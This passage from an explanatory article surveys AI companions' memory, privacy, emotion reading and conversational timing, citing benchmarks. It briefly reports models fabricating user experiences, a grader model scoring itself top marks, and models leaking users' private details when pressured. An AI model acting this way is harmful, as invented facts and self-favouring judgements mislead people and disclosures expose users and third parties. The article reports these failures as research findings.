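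Products were further behind. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot, NEO, in October 2025, the company planned to have a person remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do by itself. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO found that a person was controlling everything it did. Robots have probably improved since, but Ege Erdil's forecast suggests that they still couldn't fold laundry at human speed in November 2026.

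The gap between AI's test results and its performance in the physical world differs greatly from one activity to another. It seems to depend on how much data a company can collect and how serious a failure would be. Waymo could collect data over millions of miles with a safety driver ready to brake, but no company has anything comparable for lifting an elderly man out of the bath.

### Results that would change minds

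Another record on ARC-AGI-3 would tell us very little, because Astra has almost no points left to gain. OpenAI's monthly success rates are more useful. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right about 2027, agents should soon complete most day-long research tasks at OpenAI, including those that require judgement about which experiment to run. If success on tasks of four to eight hours levels off at around half while benchmark scores keep rising, he should move his date back by years. The clumsiness of robots is only weak evidence against his forecast, since most AI research happens on computers.

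People who expect general intelligence to take longer should change their minds if AI agents succeed at jobs that nobody has prepared for them. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with 50 papers would be informative if it included attempts by human researchers and the authors didn't know which were which. If they accepted the agents' work as often as the humans', it would be difficult to argue that AI lacks research judgement. An equivalent test for ordinary business would have AI run 20 shops and people run another 20 for a year, with no engineers fixing the AI's tools.

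Testing LeCun's claim would require a robot that can do housework in homes it has never visited, without a remote operator. He would be wrong about what current methods lack if the robot ran on a language model extended with images and movements. If it instead ran on the kind of world model he is building, he would be right about the method, but AGI might still arrive sooner than he expects.

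## Memory and learning from experience

A language model can discuss a user's divorce with her all evening and have no memory of it the next day, unless the software around it has kept a record. A robot with a similar weakness would be tiresome even if it could tidy any kitchen, because its owner would have to show it every morning where the plates go.

### Why a model forgets a conversation

A model's weights are fixed, so a conversation does not change the model. When a user starts a new chat, the context window no longer contains her earlier words, and she gets exactly the same model as a stranger would.

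Companies update a model's weights centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Such an update might teach the model who won an election, but it isn't meant to teach the model the name of one user's brother.

Developers can keep more of the conversation in the window, keep notes outside the model and look them up, or change the weights.

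### Longer context windows

The simplest remedy is to give the model the whole conversation history each time it replies. Someone who talks with a companion for half an hour a day might exchange about 4,500 words with it, or roughly 6,000 fragments of text. At that rate, a model that can take in a million fragments at once would reach its limit in five and a half months, and two years of conversation would come to more than four million fragments.

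Long histories also require a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each fragment with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n fragments. Doubling the history therefore quadruples the work. Companies can save the results of earlier comparisons, but the model still has to compare each new fragment it writes with the whole history.

A model may also use a long history badly, even when the history fits in its window. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about users whose conversations were between 11,000 and 19,000 fragments long. Ministral 8B, a small model that nominally accepts 128,000 fragments, scored 0.42 out of 2 with a window of 20,000 and 0.56 with only 2,000. A larger Mistral model did best with 8,000. Both models are old, and newer ones cope much better with long texts.

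### Retrieval memory, step by step

The notes in a retrieval memory may be plain text, entries in a searchable index, or a structured record that links people and events, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains. A typical system works like this:

1. **Extract.** After a conversation, or during it, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes it as short notes.
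2. **Store.** The software saves each note with its date. An *embedding* model also turns the note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that notes about similar things get similar lists.
3. **Search.** When the user sends a message, the software turns the message into numbers in the same way and finds the notes whose numbers are closest.
4. **Insert.** The software pastes the best few notes into the context window, where the model reads them along with the message.
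5. **Revise.** When the software learns something new, it corrects, merges or retires old notes.

The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search finds notes about the same subject as the message but can't check whether they are still true.

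### A hospital, a funeral and a phone call

Suppose a user tells her companion on 10 January, "Mum's in hospital. I ring her every evening." On 10 February she says, "The funeral was lovely. My brother read a poem." On 10 March she says, "I should ring home."

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning. For illustration, the table uses three, which represent family contact, illness and mourning.

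| Text | Family contact | Illness | Mourning | Similarity to the March message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March message: "I should ring home" | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| January note: mother in hospital, daily calls | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| February note: funeral, brother's poem | 0.28 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The January note ranks well above the other because it is about phoning a relative. If the software inserts only that note, the model may reply, "Good idea! How is your mum getting on in hospital?" Fetching two notes would prevent the mistake here, but a real store might hold hundreds, and dozens about relatives and phone calls could rank above the one about the funeral.

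Favouring recent notes doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the software halves a note's score for every 30 days of its age. By 10 March the January note has fallen to about 0.20 and the February note to about 0.15, so the outdated note still ranks higher. A faster decay would reverse the order, but it would also push facts that never expire, such as the user's allergy to penicillin, far down the ranking.

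To avoid the mistake, the system has to reason about time. A hospital stay followed by a funeral suggests that the mother has died, but the user never said whose funeral it was, and it could have been an uncle's. The system should record the death as probable and look for confirmation in the rest of what the user said.

It then has to revise its notes. It should keep the January note as a record of something that ended, rather than delete it, because the user may want to talk about those weeks in hospital. Other notes depend on this one, such as those about the daily calls, a plan to take her mother to the seaside at Easter, and a reminder to buy a birthday card in April.

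Even with correct notes, the March message is hard to answer. "Home" might mean her father, or a house where nobody lives now. If the notes show that her father lives there, the companion could ask how he has been. Otherwise, it would do better to ask what made her think of home.

*STALE* (2026) tests this kind of problem with 400 expert-checked scenarios in which a later remark by the user makes an earlier memory untrue without directly contradicting it. Models that recognised the change did not always act on it. In our example, such a model could correctly say that the mother had died and still suggest a birthday present for her. Models also tended to accept questions based on the old fact, like "Which ward should I send the flowers to?" Changes that should cancel several other memories were especially hard.

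*STALE* also describes CUPMem, a system that checks which memories are still valid when it writes a new one. This improved results substantially. That makes sense, because when the system records the funeral in February, it can look for notes the funeral affects. If it waits until March, it has to find the note about the funeral from a remark about a phone call.

### Tests of memory over many conversations

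Two benchmarks from 2024, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, shaped most later tests of conversational memory. According to Chen and colleagues, LoCoMo has 10 long conversations, with questions about single facts, combinations of facts and the order of events. LongMemEval has 500 questions, some of which test whether an assistant notices that a fact has changed or admits that it doesn't know. Both benchmarks mostly test facts that somebody stated outright.

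ES-MemEval uses conversations about emotional problems, where the important facts are often scattered. In one example, a user feels overwhelmed by her sister's engagement, and the reason is clear only if the model remembers a breakup from months earlier. Chen and colleagues created 18 virtual users, starting from real support conversations. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help extend each user's life story and to write further conversations, which people then checked. Each user's history covers 15 months and 22 conversations on average.

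The benchmark has 1,209 questions, 125 summarising tasks and 34 scenarios for new conversations. Chen and colleagues tested five models with and without retrieval, which fetched the four past conversations that best matched the question. The table gives GPT-4o's scores out of 2 for answering questions.

| Ability | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 1.22 | 1.46 |
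| Reasoning about time | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Noticing contradictions | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Declining to answer when it lacks the facts | 1.67 | 1.30 |
| Understanding the user's traits and state | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| All questions | 1.25 | 1.33 |

Retrieval helped most with facts and contradictions, but barely helped with questions about time or with understanding the user. It also made GPT-4o worse at declining questions it lacked the information to answer, perhaps because the model treats any retrieved text as grounds for an answer. In the hospital example, a companion that found an old note about the ward could answer with more confidence but less accuracy.

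The scores for new conversations are less reliable. GPT-4o played the user, was one of the tested models and scored the results, and it gave itself 5 out of 5 for long-term memory with retrieval. On a separate measure, its replies reflected only 38% of the relevant observations about the user. GPT-4o also gave the older GPT-3.5 2.95 for long-term memory when that model had no access to the past. GPT-3.5 had invented plausible experiences for the user, and GPT-4o gave it credit for them.

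In *LifeSide*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with 2,000 simulated people and 111,674 tasks. Software gave each person two to three years of events and a background based on census data, then generated about 57 conversations per person. At each turn, the simulated user has a private thought and makes a more guarded remark. The companion sees only the remark, while the AI that grades the companion's emotional support also sees the thought.

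Wu and colleagues gave nine models the full history of conversations, about 30,000 fragments per person.

| Task | Average of nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing details of a past event | 34% | 41% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Following a user's feelings through related events | 53% | 56% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Inferring traits the user never stated | 34% | 40% (GPT-5.4 mini) |
| Updating its picture of the user | 56% | 60% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
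| Emotional companionship | 29% | 37% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

These are mostly smaller, cheaper models, so GPT-6 Astra might do considerably better. The people are also simulated, and Wu and colleagues accept that their AI marker lacks a human counsellor's judgement. Still, all nine models were given the necessary conversations, so a failed search can't explain their low scores.

Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-5 mini seven retrieval and memory systems in turn, each fetching eight records in place of the whole history. Most of the systems made the companion worse at updating its picture of the user. Its score for recalling the cause of the user's distress rose slightly, from 0.85 out of 5 to around 1, but its score for empathy fell from 2.00 to between 1.56 and 1.85, and for helping the user to calm down from 1.52 to below 1. The systems almost never fetched all the evidence needed to answer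 a question.

Retrieval improved the overall question scores of all five models in ES-MemEval, so the results of the two benchmarks seem to conflict. This is probably because the older models either read long histories badly or had context windows too small for them, so a good selection helped. GPT-5 mini could read the full history, and cutting it to eight records removed information needed to answer the questions. A person who has used a companion for several years may have a history too long for any context window, in which case the companion can use only a selection of it.

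### Writing experience into the weights

The remaining remedy is to train the model on what the user has told it, so that it no longer needs notes. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. This happens because the network uses the same weights for many things.

Training a network on a new example can spoil its answer to an old one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. For the input (1, 1) it outputs 2, which is correct. Now we train it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but it outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

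The weights 3 and −1 would give the correct answers to both examples. Training on both examples together produces these weights, but training on the new example alone doesn't. Developers apply this idea in *replay*, where they mix old material into the new training.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how serious the forgetting is. They taught small Qwen3 models 20 invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold enough, and merged the changes into the weights after each fact before teaching the next. At the end they asked new questions about the first 19.

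When training repeated each fact in the same words, the main model answered 1% of these questions correctly. When training used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the model answered 46% correctly. On a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%. The improvement came mainly from using varied examples for the later facts, which protected the earlier ones. Using varied examples for an earlier fact did little to protect it.

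The training also damaged the model's other abilities. After it was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. In a companion, that loss would outweigh the benefit of learning 20 things about its user.

The model sometimes retained part of a fact it seemed to have forgotten. When it could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept about 69% of the extra probability it had gained from training. When the model failed, it often gave a more recent fact instead of the correct one. O'Neill and colleagues work at a lab run by Baseten, which sells services for running AI models. They used models far smaller than Astra, and most of the facts contradicted what the models had already learned, which a user's news about her family usually wouldn't.

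Training every weight for every user would take a lot of computation. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) needs less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the add-on might consist of two strips, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the block. The strips contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the block's 16.8 million. O'Neill and colleagues mostly used this method and still found forgetting, so a small add-on is not enough to prevent it.

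Testing a model that learns after release may be harder than paying for the learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such learning is "loss of certification", since every safety review and benchmark result refers to the old weights. If each user's model learned separately, a company with a million users would have a million slightly different models and couldn't thoroughly test each one. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing its released file. That would help operators keep track of what they are running, but learning still changes the model's behaviour, so an old test may no longer describe it.

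### Current work on continual learning

Researchers are trying to make models flexible enough to learn and stable enough to keep what they know. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) calls this a dilemma because each aim tends to interfere with the other. One of the main compromises is replay, which means training a model again on saved experiences. *CLaaS* (2026) saves experiences from a model's use after release, along with feedback on how it did, and trains the model on them repeatedly so that it needs fewer new examples.

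Several recent proposals combine notes with training. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) describes a system that saves selected facts as notes, then periodically trains the model on the notes it has kept. In the paper's own test, the system stored less than one that kept everything and performed nearly as well. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends training a pattern into the model's weights only after the agent has confirmed it repeatedly, and turning it back into text for correction when new evidence contradicts it.

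In the *complementary learning systems* theory of human memory, the hippocampus learns individual events quickly, and the cortex slowly absorbs what they have in common as the brain replays them. A companion modelled on this theory would store "her mother is in hospital" as a note, since it could be false within weeks. If the user had reacted badly ten times to cheerful remarks after bad news, that lesson might be worth training into the weights.

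Businesses can already buy something similar. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has raised $45 million for a platform that automatically retrains open models on feedback from a customer's applications. Its customers include Harvey, which uses it to teach models to analyse contracts. Learning one trade from many examples is easier than learning about one person from a few, as a companion must. The report also gives no measurements of how much Trajectory's models forget.

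### What products remember

Lee (2024) notes in *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* that ChatGPT has been able to remember things from past conversations since February 2024. Products announced in autumn 2026 use memory for longer projects. Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that OpenAI's Dots, released on 29 September, keep context across a user's projects and continue working after the user closes ChatGPT. Meta's Muse agent remembers details about a user and applies them to later tasks. Google's Gemini Spark also works in the background, even when the user's phone is locked.

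These are mainly assistants. Remembering which report format someone prefers is much easier than remembering what upsets her, and a mistake matters less. None of the features Shivam describes requires a model to update its weights for each user.

### The privacy cost

The more a companion remembers about its users, the more private information it could expose. Lee points out that users can protect themselves by saying less, but then the companion learns less about them. Users may confess the same things to an AI as to a therapist, but the AI may have none of the therapist's strict duties of confidentiality. A lost or stolen phone, or a connection to another application, could expose those confessions. Shivam reports that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 applications.

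Users sometimes disclose information about other people. The woman with the sick mother may have agreed to let a company store her conversations, but those include her mother's diagnosis, which her mother never agreed to share with the company.

Even a companion that keeps its records secure has to decide what to tell other people. If the user asks it to email her manager for a day off, it should probably mention a family matter and leave out the panic attacks she has had since the funeral. LifeSide tests this kind of judgement. When models wrote messages to parents, mentors or institutions, they broke the privacy rules in about 12% of cases on average. When somebody tried to trick or pressure them into revealing secrets, the average rose to 23%, and GPT-5 mini's rate was 43%.

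Wu and colleagues found that models that answered more completely also tended to reveal more. But under pressure, GLM-5.1 gave slightly more complete answers than GPT-5 mini and broke the rules in only 13% of cases. Developers can therefore probably make companions much more discreet without making them less useful.

Users should also be able to delete what they have said. A company that stores this in notes can find and erase the entry and any copies, but a fact trained into a model's weights has no single entry to erase. O'Neill and colleagues found that traces of a fact can remain after a model stops answering questions about it, which suggests that a failure to answer is poor evidence that the fact has been deleted.

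Deletion can hurt users too. Lee describes the distress of users when Soulmate, a companion app, shut down abruptly. A user who has confided in a companion for years might reasonably want her own copy of its notes.

### Whether a store of notes is real memory

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval hides the lack of a memory that develops with experience, and that a system that depends on retrieval will struggle to learn properly or to understand a person over a long period. They suggest adding a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, such as a LoRA add-on. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can write down lessons at the end of every day, but the model that reads them the next morning is no more skilled than it was before.

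The opposite answer is that memory is whatever lets a system use its past, wherever the record is kept. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. DeepMind's framework is close to this view, since it scores the whole system on how much it retains, regardless of how it does so.

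*Externalise the Memory* (2026) offers experimental support for notes. Adding retrieval to an embodied agent raised its score by 34 percentage points, with its weights held fixed. Training had taught the agent the correction that was right on average, while retrieval supplied the one that suited the situation. A companion might learn from training that its user likes short replies, but need a note to know that she wants longer ones when she talks about her mother. The paper leaves open whether a better training method could teach both kinds of correction.

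The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* accepts that records of particular events belong in an external store, and reserves the weights for lasting rules and skills. *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026) similarly recommends retrieval for facts and training for behaviour that should continue when the notes are no longer in the context window. The camps still disagree about whether notes can change how a companion behaves when nothing in the conversation prompts a search for them.

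Hendrycks and colleagues' own test can't settle this. They tell an AI that a fact has changed, such as a user's weight, give it a week of other experiences, and then ask for a calculation that depends on the new figure. This is a good test of revision, and it resembles the hospital example. But testers must start a new session and switch off external tools. If the store of notes counts as an external tool, a system that relies on it will fail, however well it works in ordinary use.

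A fairer test would let each system use its own method and compare how they behave. Researchers could start with three copies of the same model and give them the same six months of conversation with a volunteer. One copy would keep notes and search them, another would update its weights, and a person would always select the right notes for the third. The volunteer would reveal a habit without ever stating it, such as not talking for days if anyone offers advice straight after bad news.

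The researchers would then present a new situation that shares no words with the earlier ones, such as a flood in her flat. People who know her well would judge the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. The researchers would repeat the test with habits that show up in two, ten or fifty conversations.

If the copy that searches its own notes did as well as the copy with updated weights, even on habits spread over fifty conversations, it would be hard to say what its memory lacked. If it did worse but the copy with hand-picked notes did well, the problem would be the search, which engineers can improve. If both copies with notes did worse than the copy with updated weights, Hendrycks and colleagues would be right.

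Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a companion, but existing results cover parts of it. In LifeSide, models given the full history inferred unstated traits only about a third of the time, so better search alone probably won't be enough. But Wu and colleagues didn't train any model's weights on the histories, so their results don't show whether that would have worked better.

Notes are clearly better than weight updates for remembering plain facts. O'Neill and colleagues' original model, with the relevant fact in its prompt, answered 91% of questions under lenient marking, while their best method of updating the weights retained fewer than half of the earlier facts under strict marking. The difference in marking exaggerates the gap, but for now a developer who wants a companion to remember next year that a user's mother has died should store that fact in notes.

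## Reading people, timing speech and keeping a steady character

Better memory would not correct some faults in AI companions. A companion may have a record that a user's mother has died and still greet the user too cheerfully, or interrupt while she is searching for a word. After a software update, it may no longer sound like the companion she knew.

### Emotions, causes and replies

Suppose a man says to his companion, "Great, they've moved my appointment again." Recognising his emotion means noticing that he isn't pleased. Inferring its cause means working out why a changed date upsets him, perhaps because he is waiting for the result of a biopsy. The companion then has to choose a reply, which depends on whether he wants sympathy, help with ringing the hospital, or just a chance to complain. It could recognise his fear and know about the biopsy but still annoy him by suggesting breathing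 exercises when he wants help with the call.

Models do very well when a test supplies the facts. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. The models tested included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are much weaker than current models. But these tests describe a situation in a paragraph and offer a choice of answers, which the man with the appointment doesn't do.

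### Theory of mind in stories and games

The classic test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look for the marble in the basket can distinguish what Sally believes from what is true. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests like this without special training. Critics replied that the tests and their answers were common in the training data.

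Rewording the story helps separate memory from reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that GPT-4 passed the original version but not always the altered ones. Some failures involved a transparent bag, whose contents a character could see. Many of these errors seem to come from a poor grasp of objects rather than beliefs, since training only on text gives a model no visual experience of transparent materials.

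*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories to compare 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so players had to consider what it predicted they would do.

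GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points, about the same as people, while GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it averaged 27.8. GPT-5 did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

A better score doesn't always mean that a model has read its opponent better. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict first raised its earnings from 14.2 to 22.4 points, although its predictions were worse than guessing. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped Gemini mainly by making it less predictable.

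### From set questions to live talk

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving a model's theory of mind leads to better conversations. They used prompts and further training that raised the scores of GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B on existing theory-of-mind tests. None of the methods reliably helped the models solve problems, write code or edit documents with a simulated user.

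The methods worked somewhat better in simulated counselling, where the best prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58. Further training lowered Llama's score for ethical conduct by up to 0.40.

Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem, such as a crisis at work, and rank anonymous replies from different versions of a model. The participants had no reliable preference. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. The improvements may have been too small to notice, or people may have wanted different things. Both models are old, so the experiment is better evidence about the tests than about what the best companions can do now.

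Single replies from models can be very good. In *HEART* (2026), 16 models and 12 people wrote the next message in 300 emotional conversations. Raters who didn't know which was which preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. People were still better at naming tension, changing their tone and helping someone see a problem differently, especially when the other person resisted. But only 20 conversations tested such resistance. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second to GPT-5.

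Each rater in *HEART* judged one message, so a model could do well without varying its approach. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, examined whole conversations. They labelled ten *tactics*, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. Human supporters repeated a tactic in their next reply 27% of the time, while models did so 50–56% of the time. At those rates, a person who had used a tactic once would repeat it in each of the next three replies about 2% of the time, and a model would do so at least 12% of the time.

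The models also gave a lot of advice and asked fewer questions than people did. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so newer ones may be less repetitive. Zhan and colleagues cut repetition by 26% by training a small model to vary its tactics while keeping its replies supportive.

Before choosing a tactic, a companion has to notice that the user needs support. In LifeSide, the benchmark of simulated people, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini recognised this need without prompting only 42.4% of the time. Adding retrieval or memory systems left the figure between 39.6% and 45.2%.

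### Nineteen people and one companion

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, studied a companion called PAIR in daily life for 14 days. They recruited 24 adults in the United States, and 19 finished. Those who finished were 13 women and six men aged 18 to 33, none of whom was receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. They completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each, with a median length of under three minutes.

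In each session, a participant described an event by text or voice. She rated how pleasant she felt, how worked up she was (*arousal*) and how much in control she felt, each from 1 to 9. PAIR made its own estimates, which she could not see until she had given her ratings. She then talked with PAIR for about ten turns and rated her feelings again. Participants also rated the advice, corrected misunderstandings and gave interviews at the end.

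Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the emotions and held the conversations. Each evening, a smaller model summarized the day in at most 150 words, including corrections and whether earlier advice had worked. The table compares PAIR's first estimates with the participants' ratings.

| Feeling | Correlation | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Control | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.7 |

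Squaring the correlations shows that PAIR's estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in pleasantness but only 6% in arousal. One likely reason for the weaker result on arousal is that PAIR converted speech to text before estimating emotion, which discarded the tone of voice. Eight participants said PAIR roughly identified what they felt but misjudged how strongly they felt it. One of them protested, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Another began to soften her wording so that PAIR wouldn't exaggerate her feelings.

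Participants nevertheless felt understood, giving PAIR an average of 5.45 out of 7. They credited its questions and the way it acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. The ratings had almost no relation to the accuracy of its estimates, though one would have been hard to detect because 96% of the ratings were 5 or higher. The result still fits Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA.

PAIR needed to understand the situation as well as name the emotion. Participants submitted 37 corrections: 15 about the emotion, eight about the situation, eight about memory and six about the kind of support they wanted. One participant, whose problem was a conflict in a relationship, thought PAIR's suggestion of a solitary leisure activity would make things worse. Others wanted PAIR to listen, but it offered solutions. Among the 12 participants who had sessions both with and without corrections, pleasantness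 fell by 0.27 points in the sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 in the others.

Across all sessions, pleasantness rose by about half a point after the conversation. It rose by 1.9 points when people began anxious and by 1.2 when they began dejected. But Quan and colleagues had no comparison group, and people at a low point often feel better soon anyway. When people began in a good mood, pleasantness fell slightly, which would be expected if part of the change was a return to normal.

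Guidance based on memory sometimes worked well. One participant told PAIR that she usually went straight home after work and felt inactive. She began going to a café instead, and PAIR later recalled the old routine and praised the change. Another participant was surprised when PAIR mentioned a small detail from a week or two earlier.

More often, participants noticed gaps. Twelve of the 19 said PAIR had forgotten something, and six said it confused when events had happened or how they were connected. It treated a three-day-old event as current even after a correction, and it mistook someone's occasional activities for habits. Six participants said it learned from their corrections, but nine said that corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them. PAIR also suggested things that some participants had already tried without success.

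The average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Over the same period, users' messages became about 4.3% shorter each day, or roughly 43% shorter by the last day. Some users had learned that short messages were enough for PAIR, while one had begun to share less because the advice was repetitive. Participants were paid up to $80 and followed a schedule of check-ins, so the study can't show how often people would use such a companion by choice.

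### Two hundred milliseconds

PAIR's users could wait a second or two for a written reply, but the same wait feels awkward in speech. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation*, timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds, ranging from close to zero in Japanese to nearly 500 milliseconds in Danish. Preparing even one word takes about 600 milliseconds, so people must start planning their answer before the other person has finished.

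The older design for a talking machine is a chain of separate programs like Alexa's, but with a language model to write the reply. Here is a plausible budget, in round numbers, for a chain that waits for the user to stop:

| Step | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Wait for enough silence to decide that the user has finished | 500 |
| Finish the transcript | 100 |
| Generate the first words | 400 |
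| Begin producing speech | 150 |
| Send the sound over the network and play it | 100 |
| Total | 1,250 |

This is about six times the human gap. Engineers can shorten the delay by having the system transcribe while the user talks and prepare a reply before she stops, but the system must discard that reply if she then says something unexpected. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports a chain with an average delay of 625 milliseconds, still about three times the human gap.

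A *full-duplex* model listens and talks at once, as people do. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, takes in a slice of the user's voice and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence. It doesn't need a separate rule to decide when a turn has ended. Because it handles sound directly, it can also learn from tone, which would help with the kind of mistake PAIR made about arousal.

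A single network can process speech without being full-duplex. GPT-4o, for example, still took turns, although OpenAI said in 2024 that it answered speech in 0.32 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for a chain built around GPT-4.

Some full-duplex models are slow to respond. *Context Spanning* (2026) reports average delays of 0.064, 0.070, 0.265 and 1.301 seconds before four systems took their turn. The slowest also missed about a third of its turns. In *D2* (2026), BayLing-Duplex needed 5.57 seconds. A quick start also does not show that the reply is good, since a model can say "Well" before it has worked out an answer.

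The need to reply quickly also limits how much a companion can think. A model that reasons for ten seconds may give a wiser answer to a difficult confession, but ten seconds of silence could sound like disapproval. *Context Spanning* describes a compromise that connects a fast speech model to a more capable language model running separately. The speech model can keep the conversation going while the other works, but it may already have set a cheerful tone by the time the better answer arrives.

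### Pauses, interruptions and listening signals

Silence is a poor sign that someone has finished, because people often pause for longer in the middle of a turn than between turns. Suppose a user pauses three times while telling a story, and each pause has a 10% chance of lasting over 700 milliseconds and a 30% chance of lasting over 300. A companion that speaks after 700 milliseconds of silence will interrupt the story 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and one that speaks after 300 will interrupt it 66% of the time.

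People avoid this by using grammar, meaning and the melody of the voice to predict when a turn will end. A method called *voice activity projection* similarly predicts who will be speaking over the next couple of seconds. It did best of 14 systems in *TurnBench* (2026), where it caught 84.5% of turn endings with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. Detection alone therefore took longer than the gap people usually leave between turns.

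It caught 94.5% of interruptions, but with a median delay of 994 milliseconds. A companion that went on talking for a second after a user said "No, stop" would seem rude. Waiting to hear the whole interruption makes the delay longer. *HiThink Turn* let its system react as soon as it detected an attempt to interrupt, which cut the average decision time from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds and raised the success rate from 89% to 98%.

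Listeners also say "mm-hm" or "right" to show that they are following. A companion should occasionally make these sounds without taking over, and it should keep talking when the user makes them. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports that its model handled such signals correctly in 98.3% of cases in the developers' own test, compared with at most 40% for competing systems. It also found that open full-duplex models did very badly on pauses unless trained specifically to wait. In *Context Spanning*, training a model to give more listening signals also made it take over the user's turn more often.

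Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used test from 2025, covers most of these behaviours. Its four parts, described in *TASTE2* (2026), test whether a model waits through pauses, gives listening signals, takes its turn promptly and adapts to an interruption. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a later version adds background speech and other people talking to the user, which matters for people who keep the television on. But the first version has only 55 samples for listening signals, and none of its four parts tests whether a model can detect that someone is silent because they are crying.

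### When a companion should speak first

A language model runs only when software calls it, so a companion can start a conversation only if the software around the model has a trigger, such as a time of day, a date in its notes or a sensor detecting someone entering the room. The software can then prompt the model to check whether there is anything worth saying.

A companion that speaks first can't be certain that the user will welcome it. Suppose a well-timed message is worth b to her, a badly timed one annoys her by an amount c, and the chance that the moment is right is p. The companion should speak when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means p must be greater than c/(b + c). If a friendly remark would please her as much at a good moment as it would annoy her at a bad one, the companion should be more than 50% sure that the moment is right. A warning about a pan on the stove might be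 worth 20 times as much as the annoyance, so a 5% chance is enough.

Estimating p is the difficult part. A message on the anniversary of a death could comfort one widow and upset another. Quan and colleagues review mixed evidence. When CareCall, which makes health check-in calls, used long-term memory, people found it more familiar and told it more about their health. Some users accepted an agent that started a conversation about planning every morning, while others resisted it. In Quan and colleagues' own study, scheduled check-ins made up 45% of sessions, and participants started the rest when something had happened.

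In 2025 Meta confirmed that it was testing chatbots that send the first message. They could do this only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, they sent no more. These limits reduce the nuisance, but they don't help a chatbot choose a good moment. Letting users say "never before ten" or "ask me about the funeral next week" would give it much better information.

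### Where a character comes from and why it drifts

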